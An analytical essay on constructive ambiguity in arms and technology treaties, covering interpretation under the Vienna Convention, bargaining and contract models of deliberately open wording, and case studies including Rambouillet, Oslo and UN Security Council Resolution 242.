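# Constructive ambiguity in arms and technology treaties: how it wins agreement and what it costs later

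## What constructive ambiguity is and how treaty wording gets its meaning

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree about a point can all accept the same text. Each government then reads the disputed passage in its own way. Such wording appears in peace agreements, Security Council resolutions and arms treaties.

A much-cited example comes from 1979, when the United States and China opened diplomatic relations. *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (The Japan Times, 2010) recounts that the United States said it "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, but only that it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. On one reading, to acknowledge a position is only to note that somebody holds it. Washington could therefore maintain that it had conceded nothing about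 Taiwan, while Beijing could point to an American statement that repeated its own formula. The newspaper suggests that the two governments might not have established relations without the word "acknowledges".

Loose wording in a treaty's preamble or title seldom does much harm. It matters more in the operative terms, those on which a duty, limit or prohibition rests. An operative term is unsettled when the signatories have not decided how it applies to a case they can foresee. An unsettled term may later become central to a compliance dispute, which is a dispute over whether a party has broken its obligations. Two governments can agree on every fact and still have such a dispute because they disagree about what the rule means.

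### Where the term comes from

Writers on diplomacy usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser and later secretary of state. The evidence is second-hand. James Sebenius is a Harvard professor who has studied Kissinger's negotiations. The Nixon Foundation's summary of an interview with him, *James Sebenius is co-author of "Kissinger the Negotiator"*, attributes the term to Kissinger but gives no date or document. Sebenius defines constructive ambiguity as writing agreements that let people proceed in ways they want but cannot openly express, often for domestic reasons.

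There is better evidence that Kissinger liked the practice than that he coined the phrase. A review of his book *On China* in the Claremont Review of Books quotes him as calling ambiguity "the lifeblood of diplomacy". But an early Kissinger book, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, quoted in Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005), describes ambiguity as a weapon the Soviets used to make their opponents hesitate, by borrowing their "legitimate" language and distorting its meaning. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that Kissinger coined the phrase. The practice is much older, since the French diplomat François de Callières warned about obscure treaty terms in the eighteenth century. It, or something very close to it, is also called "creative", "intentional" or "diplomatic" ambiguity.

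### Carelessness, silence and deception

In constructive ambiguity, negotiators see the competing readings of a text and deliberately leave them unresolved. Other treaty language is open only because the drafters were in a hurry or failed to foresee a case. The text alone often does not show which of the two happened. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, applies the label "intentional ambiguity" to Resolution 1441, the Security Council's 2002 text on Iraqi weapons. A later update of that article, *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), counts redundancies and contradictions among the deliberate devices, though both look like bad drafting to anyone who does not know the negotiations.

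Silence on a subject works differently. If a treaty on nuclear tests doesn't mention missiles, the parties have no missile clause to argue over. International law's default for such gaps is called the *Lotus* principle, after a 1927 court case. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026), a study of how old rules apply to new technology, summarises it as the logic that whatever the law does not explicitly prohibit, it implicitly permits. Silence therefore favours the state that wants to act more than an open term does, because an open term gives the other side something to argue from.

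Deception is harder to distinguish from constructive ambiguity. In Pehar's reconstruction, party A knows that a clause has two meanings, while party B has noticed only one. After B signs, A insists on the other meaning, and B cannot prove A wrong because the words allow that reading. Pehar cites the political scientist Fred Iklé, who thought that Stalin had used the Yalta declaration of 1945 in this way to justify taking over Poland. But Pehar also notes that Averell Harriman, an American ambassador, recalled that President Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities and did not mind them. If Harriman was right, Yalta was a bad bargain, but its wording did not trick Roosevelt.

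Ambiguity is constructive only if all the parties know about it. Mikhail Troitskiy, a Moscow political analyst quoted in RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), says that ambiguity can serve the common good "if practiced consensually". *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, a philosophy blog post on Pehar's article, likewise says that the ambiguity does not fool the parties, who expect to gain from it.

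Constructive ambiguity can fail even when all sides know about it, as the 1999 talks at Rambouillet, near Paris, showed. The Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence from Yugoslavia, and the Serb delegation would accept no later change without the consent of all signatories. The mediators wrote that after three years an international meeting would determine a mechanism for a final settlement, based partly on "the will of the people". The Kosovo Albanians asked for "explicit will of its people", and the mediators refused. According to Pehar, the Serbs fully understood what the mediators were doing. Wolfgang Petritsch, the European Union's mediator, told the Serbian president that the drafters had deliberately chosen open wording to do justice to both positions, and advised him to set out the Serb reading in a side letter.

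The president never sent one. Pehar points to another article of the draft, which made the foreign head of the implementation mission the final authority on interpreting the civilian parts of the agreement. That official could have overruled a Serb reading of the clause. Pehar also says the United States had already privately assured the Kosovo Albanians that the clause meant a referendum, though another scholar he cites says only that a delegation "may have indicated a willingness" to give such an assurance. Serbia rejected the draft, and NATO's air strikes followed. Pehar argues that American diplomats wanted this refusal, based partly on a remark by an aide to the secretary of state. Even without that claim, the case suggests that constructive ambiguity works only if each side thinks it has some chance of winning the later argument.

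### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

Political scientists tend to use these words interchangeably, but they name different properties. A word or sentence is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct readings. In Pehar's example, "The spy put out the torch," the spy either displayed the torch or extinguished it, and there is no third meaning between the two. In conversation, we can normally tell from the context which is meant. In a treaty, there may be too little context to decide, or the context may support both readings.

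A *vague* word has one core meaning but no clear boundary. Suppose a park bans large dogs. A Great Dane must stay out and a dachshund may come in, but nobody can say at what height a dog becomes large.

*Generality* is how much a word covers. Canfil illustrates it with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. An 1885 rule against "horse-drawn carriages" would have been clear, but it would not have covered the first "horseless carriage", which appeared within a year. A rule against "vehicles" would have covered the motor car without amendment, since almost anyone would agree that a car is a vehicle. The word is general but still fairly clear. It is also somewhat vague, because a child's pedal car may or may not count as a vehicle, but generality and vagueness are separate properties.

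Canfil, who has tested the effects of vague and general rules on trained lawyers, classes vagueness as an extreme form of ambiguity in which meanings are graded rather than discrete. For treaties, it is more useful to separate the two because they need different fixes. The parties can fix an ambiguous clause by choosing one of its possible meanings. To fix a vague clause, they must agree on a cutoff, often a number, and each will want a different one. A general term may need no fix, or only a list of exceptions.

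### How drafters leave a term open

Two hypothetical states share a strait and want to limit the armed ships in it. Each of the invented phrases below leaves open a point that their negotiators could not agree on.

| Device | Invented phrase | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped word | "Each party shall withdraw patrol boats from the strait." | Without "all" before "patrol boats", whether some may stay |
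| Language versions that differ | English: "shall suspend patrols"; French: "mettra fin aux patrouilles" (will end patrols) | Whether patrols may resume |
| An undefined noun | "Neither party shall station warships in the strait." | Whether an armed coastguard cutter is a warship |
| An elastic adjective | "Neither party shall keep a significant naval force there." | How many ships are significant |
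| A soft verb | "The treaty calls upon each party to share its patrol schedules." | Whether a party that keeps its schedules secret has broken a duty |
| A right without its content | "Nothing here affects each party's right to defend its coast." | Which weapons and measures the right includes |
| Silence about who decides | "These limits lapse if either party violates them." | Who determines that a violation has taken place |

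Dropped words and differing language versions usually produce ambiguity in the strict sense, with two distinct readings that a lawyer can write down. The adjective produces vagueness, and an undefined noun may be general, vague or both. With the soft verb, everyone knows what conduct the drafters had in mind, and the only doubt is whether it is compulsory. Silence about who decides is probably the most consequential of the seven, since it can leave a clause open to dispute even when every word in it is clear.

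### How interpreters read a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty, so a government cannot simply declare its own reading correct. International courts treat these articles as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the convention, such as the United States.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the terms, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, any annexes, and agreements that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. Suppose one of the two coastal states sends a coastguard cutter with a deck gun into the strait. Ordinary meaning helps that state a little, since most people picture a warship as a navy vessel. But if the preamble states that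 the aim is a strait free of naval guns, the treaty's purpose counts against the cutter.

The same article requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement among the parties on what a term means (a "subsequent agreement"), and any later practice that establishes that the parties agree. If both coastguards sailed armed cutters through the strait for ten years and neither government protested, that would be strong evidence that cutters are allowed. Interpreters must also take into account other rules of international law that apply between the parties. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, a warship must, among other things, belong to a state's armed forces. By that definition, whether a cutter is a warship would depend on how each state organises its coastguard. The American coastguard is a branch of the armed forces.

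Drafting history ranks lower. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use it to confirm a reading, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If an early draft said "armed vessels" and the delegates then replaced this with "warships", the change would favour the cutter. But drafting history tends to be of little help where the ambiguity was deliberate, because the record will show two delegations with opposite intentions, and each may have made speeches during the talks so that its lawyers could quote them later.

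Article 33 deals with languages. Each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and the terms presumably mean the same in all of them. If a difference survives every other rule, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to object and purpose. It is not obvious how anyone would reconcile "suspend" with "end". The American and Chinese governments have a real problem of this kind: the Chinese version of the 1979 communiqué renders both "recognizes" and "acknowledges" as *chengren*, a verb whose senses run from acknowledging to agreeing. (A communiqué is rarely a treaty, but the difficulty is the same.)

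### Who settles the reading

Someone still has to weigh the arguments based on these rules, and within a state a court does this. But the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. Governments rarely consent in advance to cases about their weapons, because the evidence is secret, the stakes are high and they might lose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause that sends disputes to the court, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for referral only by mutual consent. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain over its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, the court held in 2016 that no legal dispute had existed when the case began, so it did not rule on what the text meant.

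So governments judge one another's compliance. Canfil divides this task into collecting the facts and matching them to the law, and observes that the second part is communal and subjective. Governments are restrained mainly by reputation, because a legal claim persuades only if third parties, including opponents, find it credible. There is also no legislature to settle disagreements afterwards. A Just Security report on a workshop about persistent disagreements in security law notes that ordinary international lawmaking often struggles to resolve them, although the range of reasonable disagreement is quite narrow on some of the issues.

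States therefore put their own readings on record early. An interpretive statement declares how a state reads a text, without claiming to change it (a statement meant to change the state's obligations is a reservation, and separate rules apply). The side letter that Petritsch proposed would have been an interpretive statement. The Kosovo Albanians did issue one at Rambouillet, declaring their understanding that a referendum would follow after three years. On its own, such a statement proves only what its author thinks. If the other parties accept it as related to the treaty, it becomes part of the context under Article 31 and gains legal weight, so diplomats take care to contradict readings they dislike. Governments also put their readings on record in the Security Council by explaining their votes. *Postscript on the Serious Consequences of Word Games*, an article in the German Law Journal,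 says its author had expected before the vote on Resolution 1441 that views stated afterwards would matter a good deal to the legality of a war.

The procedure for adopting a text also affects how much of it stays open to interpretation. Many disarmament talks work by consensus, so any state can block adoption by objecting to a single word. A delegation that dislikes a clause may also choose not to object. A chair who faces one holdout can abandon the text or soften the disputed term until the holdout stops objecting. The holdout can then join the consensus and put its own reading in an interpretive statement the same day.

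## Why rival states sign wording they read differently

Two states that sign wording they read differently get an agreement now and postpone an argument that may never come. Suppose a treaty bars "warships" from a strait without defining the word. State A wants the ban to cover armed coastguard cutters, but State B owns twelve and wants to keep using them.

Both navies leave on the day the treaty takes effect. Each government saves the cost of its patrols, their destroyers no longer risk colliding, and both can tell their voters that they got what they wanted. They have postponed only the question of the cutters, which nobody will ever have to answer if B keeps its cutters in port.

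The trouble starts if B sends a cutter through the strait. A can protest, but if B ignores the protest, A must decide whether to give up the whole treaty over one small ship. If A keeps quiet, its silence will gradually become evidence that the treaty permits cutters. A may also be in a weaker position than it was during the talks, when it could still refuse to sign, because its navy has since gone home and B has a cutter in the strait.

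### The bargain in numbers

Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to A, and having no treaty is worth 0. If A insists on a definition that covers cutters, B will sign with probability 0.4, so insisting is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. B will certainly sign the version without a definition. With probability *p*, that version leads to a dispute that costs A an amount *D*, so it is worth 100 − *pD*. Open wording is the better choice when

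100 − *pD* > 40, or *p* < 60/*D*.

If *D* is 100, the break-even point is *p* = 0.6. At *p* = 0.3, the open text is worth 70 and A should sign it. At *p* = 0.8, it is worth 20, and A should hold out for the definition even though it will probably end up with no treaty. When the loss from a dispute equals the value of the treaty, A is comparing the chance of losing the deal later with the chance of never getting it, so the break-even point equals the chance that precise talks fail.

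The result depends heavily on *D*, which is also the number that governments are most likely to get wrong.

| What A expects from a dispute | *D* | Open wording is better if | Worth at *p* = 0.3 | Worth at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance of winning | 100 | *p* < 0.6 | 70 | 20 |
| A 90% chance of winning | 52 | always | 84.4 | 58.4 |
| The treaty collapses late, with a fifth of its benefits still to come | 20 | always | 94 | 84 |
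| The treaty collapses early, after A has scrapped ships that B kept | 250 | *p* < 0.24 | 25 | −100 |

The first two rows rest on the same dispute. The dispute lowers A's payoff by 40 whoever wins, and losing it lowers the payoff by another 120. With even odds, A's expected loss is 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100. If A's lawyers put the chance of winning at 90 percent, the expected loss falls to 40 + 0.1 × 120 = 52, and the open text looks attractive even at *p* = 0.8. B's lawyers may well have told B the same thing. Both governments then sign, but they can't both have a 90 percent chance of winning. If the true odds are even and the numbers are the same for B, each has accepted a text worth 20 and turned down an alternative worth 40. At Rambouillet, the Serbs seem to have refused because they thought they would lose the later argument. Overconfidence on both sides instead leads them to sign treaties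 that neither should have signed.

A very cautious government would make the reverse mistake. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies private contracts in which one party judges each action by its worst possible outcome, and shows that the other party can gain by keeping the first uncertain. A government that judged treaties this way would consider only the case in which it loses a dispute and is left with 100 − 160 = −60, so it would refuse to sign however unlikely that loss was.

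A dispute that destroys a treaty may do a lot of harm or very little. If a treaty would give a state 10 units of benefit a year for ten years but collapses after the eighth, the state has already gained 80 and loses only the last 20. A collapse is dangerous when it comes early and one side has already given up something it can't quickly replace. Ambiguous terms are therefore riskier in a treaty that requires states to destroy weapons than in one that requires them only to keep ships in port.

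A treaty's duration also affects *p*. A 5 percent chance of a dispute each year means about a 23 percent chance of at least one over five years and 64 percent over twenty. If the loss from a dispute is always 100, the same wording is a good choice for a five-year treaty and a slightly bad one for a twenty-year treaty.

The example assumes that A gains 100 from any treaty, although a precise text might contain B's definition rather than A's and so be worth less to A. It also takes the 0.4 as given.

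### Why lasting deals are harder to agree on

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers one explanation for why states are unlikely to agree on precise terms. He argues that states find it harder to choose an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Many political scientists had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because each state can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts that it helps states keep an agreement once they have chosen one.

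His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each state holds out and pays the cost of having no agreement until one gives in. In the second phase, they carry out the chosen deal, and each is tempted to cheat. If both deals are enforceable and the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is

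(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *x* − *y* is the gap between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's example, the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year and *r* is 10 percent, so the expected delay is one year. If the states care more about the future and *r* falls to 2 percent, the delay rises to five years, because they value a lasting better deal more and mind waiting another year for it less.

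Fearon does not model open wording, but his formula suggests why it helps. If negotiators halve the gap to 0.5 by taking the most contested term out of the bargaining, the expected delay in the one-year example falls to just under six months. This works only if the states care less about the question once it is postponed. If both are sure that somebody will have to settle it next year, the stakes are nearly as high as before, and they may fight as hard over minor details of the wording as they would have over a definition.

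Fearon offers suggestive evidence for the model but does not claim to have tested it properly. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon concedes that when states can offer any compromise between the two deals, bargaining theory no longer gives a clear prediction about delay.

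### What economists mean by strategic ambiguity

Economists have similarly asked why private contracts often leave duties vague even when a lot of money is at stake. The traditional answers are that complete contracts cost too much to write and that nobody can foresee everything. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, offer another answer: when a court cannot verify some of what the parties promise, it is often best to leave other duties unspecified too, even ones it could verify.

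Sanga (2017), in a working paper also called *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explains the logic with a simple case. One party should do *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other should do *x*, *y* and *z*, but no court can tell whether the second party has done *x*. If the contract requires everything except *x*, the second party can skip *x* and still get the benefit of *a*. If the contract also leaves out *a*, the first party can withhold *a* until it sees the second party do *x*.

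In the strait, *x* might be B's promise to keep its submarines away. A's navy is fairly sure of what it hears on its hydrophones but couldn't prove it to anyone else. So the treaty does not fix how many coastal radars A may run, and A switches some of them off for as long as it hears no submarines. As Sanga describes it, Bernheim and Whinston's result holds only if the parties act in sequence and each side's performance makes the other's more worthwhile. Sanga shows that the same result can arise in repeated dealings when the parties are moderately patient, since very patient parties need no contract and very impatient ones will cheat even with one.

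Sanga also tested the idea on executives' contracts at large American technology companies. California courts won't enforce a promise not to work for a competitor, while most other states will if the promise is reasonable. Even so, 26 percent of the California contracts contained such a promise, compared with 85 percent elsewhere. The California contracts with the promise almost always spread severance pay over the period the promise covered, and tied the payments to it in a way that probably made the payments unenforceable too. The employer could therefore stop paying if the executive joined a competitor. Elsewhere, companies typically paid an enforceable lump sum. This is good evidence that skilled drafters sometimes weaken one term to gain leverage over another, although Sanga studied what the contracts said, not whether people followed them.

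Bernheim and Whinston explain why a treaty might leave one party free to choose, for example by letting A run as many radars as it likes. They call this ambiguity, but A and B agree on what the treaty allows. They therefore don't explain why two parties would sign the word "warships" while disagreeing about what it covers.

Albert Choi and George Triantis come closer to that problem in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010). They study company takeovers, where the contract often lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target company. They argue that the expense of litigating a vague word like "material" can be useful because it discourages buyers from bringing weak claims. In the strait model, this means that *p* and *D* are not independent, since a government will hesitate to start a dispute that would do it a lot of harm. But the argument depends on a court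 that can end the dispute, and arms treaties rarely have one.

Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai (2015), in *Constructive Ambiguity*, turn such arguments into advice for drafters of patent and copyright licences. They think ambiguity suits long-term contracts that depend on a continuing relationship and deal with an uncertain market. They would be precise about core matters and tolerate open wording on peripheral ones, and they sort matters by probability, significance and timing. These criteria correspond fairly well to *p*, *D* and how late the dispute comes. They limit their argument to sophisticated parties with roughly equal bargaining power, a condition that many pairs of states don't meet.

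The parties must also be able to check whether a precise term is being followed. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) treats the evidence needed to prove a breach as something the contract's author must design along with the contract. If A cannot count B's cutters, a limit of six is little more useful to A than a limit of "few".

### A model of vague climate treaties

*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) applies this reasoning directly to treaties. In its model, states differ in institutional capacity, meaning how much pollution a given policy cuts, and each state knows only its own capacity. A moderator chooses how precise the treaty is, from 0 (completely vague) to 1 (completely precise). Each government then weighs the policy its voters want against its reputation abroad. Falling short of the treaty hurts that reputation more when the treaty is precise.

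In the model, the government of a country with average capacity moves a fraction *ar*/(1 + *ar*) of the way from the policy it would choose alone to the cooperative one, where *a* is the treaty's precision and *r* is how much the government cares about its reputation relative to its voters. If it cares equally about both, a fully precise treaty moves it halfway and a treaty with precision 0.25 moves it a fifth of the way. A completely vague treaty has no effect, and neither does a fully precise one if the government doesn't care about its reputation.

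In this model, a more precise text loses members when the negotiating states' capacity is mostly low or evenly spread. But precision can attract states when most of them have high capacity, because each expects its own membership to raise the standard for everyone else.

Kassab and Zaki then compare five ozone and climate treaties and report that vagueness was associated with less ratification and higher carbon dioxide emissions. The ratification finding is weak because they score vagueness for each country by multiplying the treaty's score by 1 if the country ratified it and by 0 if it did not, so the measure already contains part of the result it is meant to explain. An earlier study of 211 environmental treaties, which they cite, found instead that precise obligations deterred states from joining. Their model is more useful than their test, mainly because it shows that the effect of vague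 wording on membership depends on which states are negotiating.

### Audiences at home

A government negotiates with its own legislature, army and voters as well as with its rival, so Sebenius's definition of constructive ambiguity includes domestic reasons. In the strait example, A's prime minister might privately accept twelve cutters but lose a vote in parliament if the treaty stated that number.

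Open wording helps rival states agree because it hides who gave up what. Kassab and Zaki draw on earlier research to argue that precise terms make a treaty's winners and losers visible, and so provoke conflict over who gets what. Their example is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set clear emissions targets for the United States and none for China. The United States never ratified it. Domestic politics can also slow the talks. Fearon notes that a leader who must get ministries and interest groups to agree on each new offer will find it hard to make offers, which encourages both sides to wait.

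The same domestic politics can make the later dispute worse. To get the treaty through, A's prime minister tells parliament that it bans cutters, and B's tells hers that it doesn't. When a cutter appears, each has a public promise to keep, so backing down does more political damage than it would have done on the day they signed. In the model, the speeches that make signing possible also raise *D*. Each government can read the other's speeches, so it may have to protest at once or appear to accept them. The ambiguity also weakens democratic oversight, because two parliaments have approved a bargain that neither fully understood.

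### What the consensus rule adds

Precise wording is much harder to adopt when every state can block a text. Suppose each delegation would accept a particular definition with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept it is 0.35 for ten delegations and 0.04 for thirty. If a dispute would wipe out the treaty's entire value, a member of the larger group should prefer open wording until the chance of a dispute reaches about 96 percent. Delegations often act in blocs, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but large consensus bodies still have a reason to adopt wording that they expect to fight about later.

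Consensus rules also protect holdouts. Fearon observes that in talks among many states, a state that holds out too long risks the others making a deal without it. When Britain slowed the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free-trade area between themselves. Under a strict consensus rule, the others can't make a separate deal unless they leave the forum, so the holdout has less to fear from delay and can press harder for softer wording.

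Majority voting would make precise texts easier to adopt, but a treaty on warships is of little use if the state with the warships votes against it and stays out. A chair may therefore prefer vague wording if it gets that state to join.

### Destructive ambiguity

Critics object that open wording often hides that the parties have no deal, which they call destructive ambiguity. Signing raises expectations, each side acts on its own reading, and when the readings conflict, each concludes that the other has cheated. Fearon's model partly supports the critics. If states think that no agreement on a subject would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and he expects some to commit to vague agreements for other political purposes.

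The Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization are a standard example. The 1993 declaration left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders to later talks. A 1995 interim agreement barred both sides from changing the status of the West Bank and Gaza before those talks ended. Palestinian leaders read this as a ban on expanding Israeli settlements. Israeli governments disagreed, and the settlements kept growing. By the time the Camp David talks failed in 2000, many people on each side thought the other had never meant to keep its word.

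Itay Fischhendler, an Israeli geographer, makes a similar argument about shared rivers in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008). In their 1994 peace treaty, Israel and Jordan agreed to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year for Jordan, but the treaty did not specify where the water would come from or who would pay for it. It also had no rule for sharing a shortage, and a severe drought in 1999 led to a dispute over how much water Israel had to deliver.

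Defenders reply that a partial deal can create the trust that a full one needs. States that have kept the easy clauses for five years know more about each other, have officials who can contact each other directly, and have more to lose from a breakdown. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai similarly argue that leaving some terms of a licence unwritten may build trust and help the parties resolve later disputes. If this is right, *p* falls as the treaty gets older, and the calculation that adds up 5 percent a year is too pessimistic.

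One way to judge between these views is to remove the open term and see whether the rest of the treaty still requires anyone to act. The strait treaty still requires two navies to leave. Oslo also brought mutual recognition and a Palestinian government in parts of the territories, so the charge that it contained no deal at all is too strong.

The more serious problem with Oslo was that one side could improve its position while the question stayed open. Each new settlement made the Palestinian reading harder to put into effect, so waiting damaged trust instead of building it. The drought gave neither Israel nor Jordan a lasting advantage of that kind. The two governments settled their quarrel over the water, and the peace treaty survived.

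## Security Council resolutions 242 and 1441

Israel and the Palestinians based the Oslo accords on United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, which they also read differently. In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, a short list of principles for a peace settlement. The two sides have never agreed on how much of the captured land it requires Israel to leave.

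The English version of Resolution 242 calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version, which *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty-Five* reproduces, has "retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit", where the *des* before *territoires* most naturally means "from the". The preamble emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". A second principle gives every state in the area the right to live "within secure and recognized boundaries", but the resolution includes no map or timetable.

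### How the word went missing

The negotiators knew they could have included the word "all". In July, a Latin American draft in the General Assembly had asked Israel to leave "all the territories" it had occupied. On 7 November, India, Mali and Nigeria submitted a similar demand to the Security Council, and the United States submitted a rival text that mentioned only "occupied territories". Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, then wrote a compromise based on the American draft.

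*Resolution 242* (McHugo 2002), a legal article that argues for full withdrawal, traces Caradon's changes through British archive files. Caradon first added the words "in the recent conflict" and a few days later the preamble on acquiring territory by war. Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, objected that the first addition created "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map", the map before the war. The American, Canadian and Danish delegates together asked Caradon to delete both phrases, but he kept them.

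The Arab states also failed to get the wording they wanted. According to the Israeli ambassador to the UN, Caradon tried to insert "the" before "territories" but backed down under American and Israeli pressure. Israeli sources also report that President Johnson refused a Soviet request for "all". Caradon meanwhile assured Arab diplomats that the phrase covered every territory taken in the war. Israel kept out both words but had to accept two phrases that favoured a full withdrawal.

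The UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), the verbatim record of the vote, leaves little doubt that the delegates knew they interpreted the resolution differently. Before the vote, India's delegate said that the draft committed the Council to withdrawal from "all the territories", listed them, and said that his vote depended on this understanding. Caradon welcomed India's decision not to press its own draft, but neither endorsed nor rejected India's interpretation. He said that all delegations had their own "views and interpretations and understandings" and that only the text would bind them.

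The ambiguity in Resolution 242 did not trick anyone. After the vote, the Soviet delegate said he had supported the resolution as India interpreted it. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, said he had voted for the draft and "not for each and every speech". Eban, who had no vote, told the Indian delegate not to read into the text words that the negotiators had excluded "deliberately and not accidentally". Even Syria, which rejected the draft, understood the ambiguity. Its delegate quoted a news agency report that Israel "could live" with the British formula because it specified neither the timing of a withdrawal nor the pre-war lines.

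### The case for each reading

Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN whom McHugo quotes, argues that Resolution 242 requires Israel to leave only some of the land because it says "from territories" without "the" or "all". McHugo answers with an imaginary park notice: "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds in the park." The notice plainly applies to all dogs and all ponds. But it states a standing rule, and a plural without "the" often doesn't mean "all" when a sentence describes a single event. "The army withdrew from villages captured on Tuesday" could be true if the army withdrew from only three of the five villages.

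McHugo's other example is better because it comes from the resolution itself, which requires guarantees of navigation "through international waterways in the area". Few people would take this to mean only some of the waterways. Even so, the grammar of the withdrawal clause allows both "all" and "some", and the second reading is also vague because it doesn't specify which territories Israel must leave or how much of them. McHugo thinks that good faith excludes such an uncertain reading if a clearer one is available. That argument depends on the Council having wanted a clear text, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

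The French version favours full withdrawal. France's delegate told the Council that it was "equally authentic" and left no room for ambiguity. He has a good argument under the Vienna Convention's presumption that all language versions of a treaty mean the same, because the English allows both readings while the French fits one of them much better. The Center for Israel Education's *November 22, 1967* argues that *des* appears only because French requires an article before the noun. This overstates the grammar, since a drafter who wanted to leave the number of territories open could have written *de territoires occupés*.

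A stronger reply is that the Council was working from the English text. Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes that the members voted on the English version, and Eban told the meeting that he would send his government only the original English text. Byers also quotes the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière as saying that some delegates would accept the resolution only in French and others only in English. If he is right, an interpreter who reconciles the two versions gives one group a deal it had refused. The Vienna rules apply to Council resolutions only by analogy, because a resolution is not a treaty.

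Both sides cite the drafting record. Supporters of partial withdrawal say that states that tried and failed to insert "all" cannot later read it into the text. McHugo points out that nobody inserted "some" either. By his count, statements by ten of the Council's fifteen members supported full withdrawal, six expressly (India, Mali, Nigeria, Bulgaria, the Soviet Union and France) and four by implication (Britain, Ethiopia, Argentina and Brazil).

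The implied support is weaker evidence than McHugo suggests. Argentina's delegate said he would have preferred a "clearer text" that included "all", so he evidently saw a gap in the adopted text. McHugo infers Britain's view partly from Caradon's praise for the Latin American states, but Caradon later defended the omission. COJS's *November 22, 1967 UN Resolution 242* quotes him as saying it would have been wrong to demand a return to the positions of 4 June 1967, which were "just armistice lines".

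McHugo warns that people who comment on a negotiation years later may have undisclosed purposes. The same caution applies to Caradon's private assurances to Arab diplomats, which McHugo takes from a history based heavily on memoirs and interviews. The public record is better evidence, and it favours the full-withdrawal reading because no member of the Council defended a partial withdrawal at the meeting. It doesn't prove that all fifteen members intended full withdrawal.

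The preamble provides the strongest argument for full withdrawal. If no state may acquire territory by war, it is hard to see how Israel could be entitled to keep any of the land without the other side's consent. The best counterargument relies on the phrase "secure and recognized boundaries". Eban told the Council that the 1949 armistice agreements had never treated the armistice lines as boundaries, so the parties still had to negotiate boundaries.

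The two positions are closer than they appear. India accepted "mutual territorial adjustments", and McHugo accepts freely negotiated exchanges of land. Some supporters of partial withdrawal would let Israel keep only small areas needed for its security. They disagree mainly about where the bargaining starts. If the clause means "all", Israel must return the whole territory or offer something for any part it wants to keep, whereas if it means "some", the Arab side must offer something to get the rest back.

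### What Resolution 242 achieved

The resolution gave the Council a unanimous position and let it send an envoy whom both sides had reason to receive. It later served as a basis for Israel's peace with Egypt. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, the 1979 treaty cited Resolution 242 and provided for withdrawal to the international border between Egypt and Mandate Palestine. The two governments thus replaced the open clause with a specific line. Because Sinai made up about nine-tenths of the land captured in 1967, some Israeli politicians have argued that Israel has already done what the resolution requires.

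The wording achieved much less in the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Delay favoured Israel there, as it later did under Oslo, because Israel held the land. On the day of the vote, the Syrian delegate read out a newspaper report that Israel had already established four settlements in the occupied territories.

McHugo thinks the Council adopted Resolution 242 as a recommendation, and that a later resolution and the Oslo accords made it binding. Governments may have accepted such a loose clause in 1967 partly because it did not yet bind the parties. Nobody had made it more precise by the time it did.

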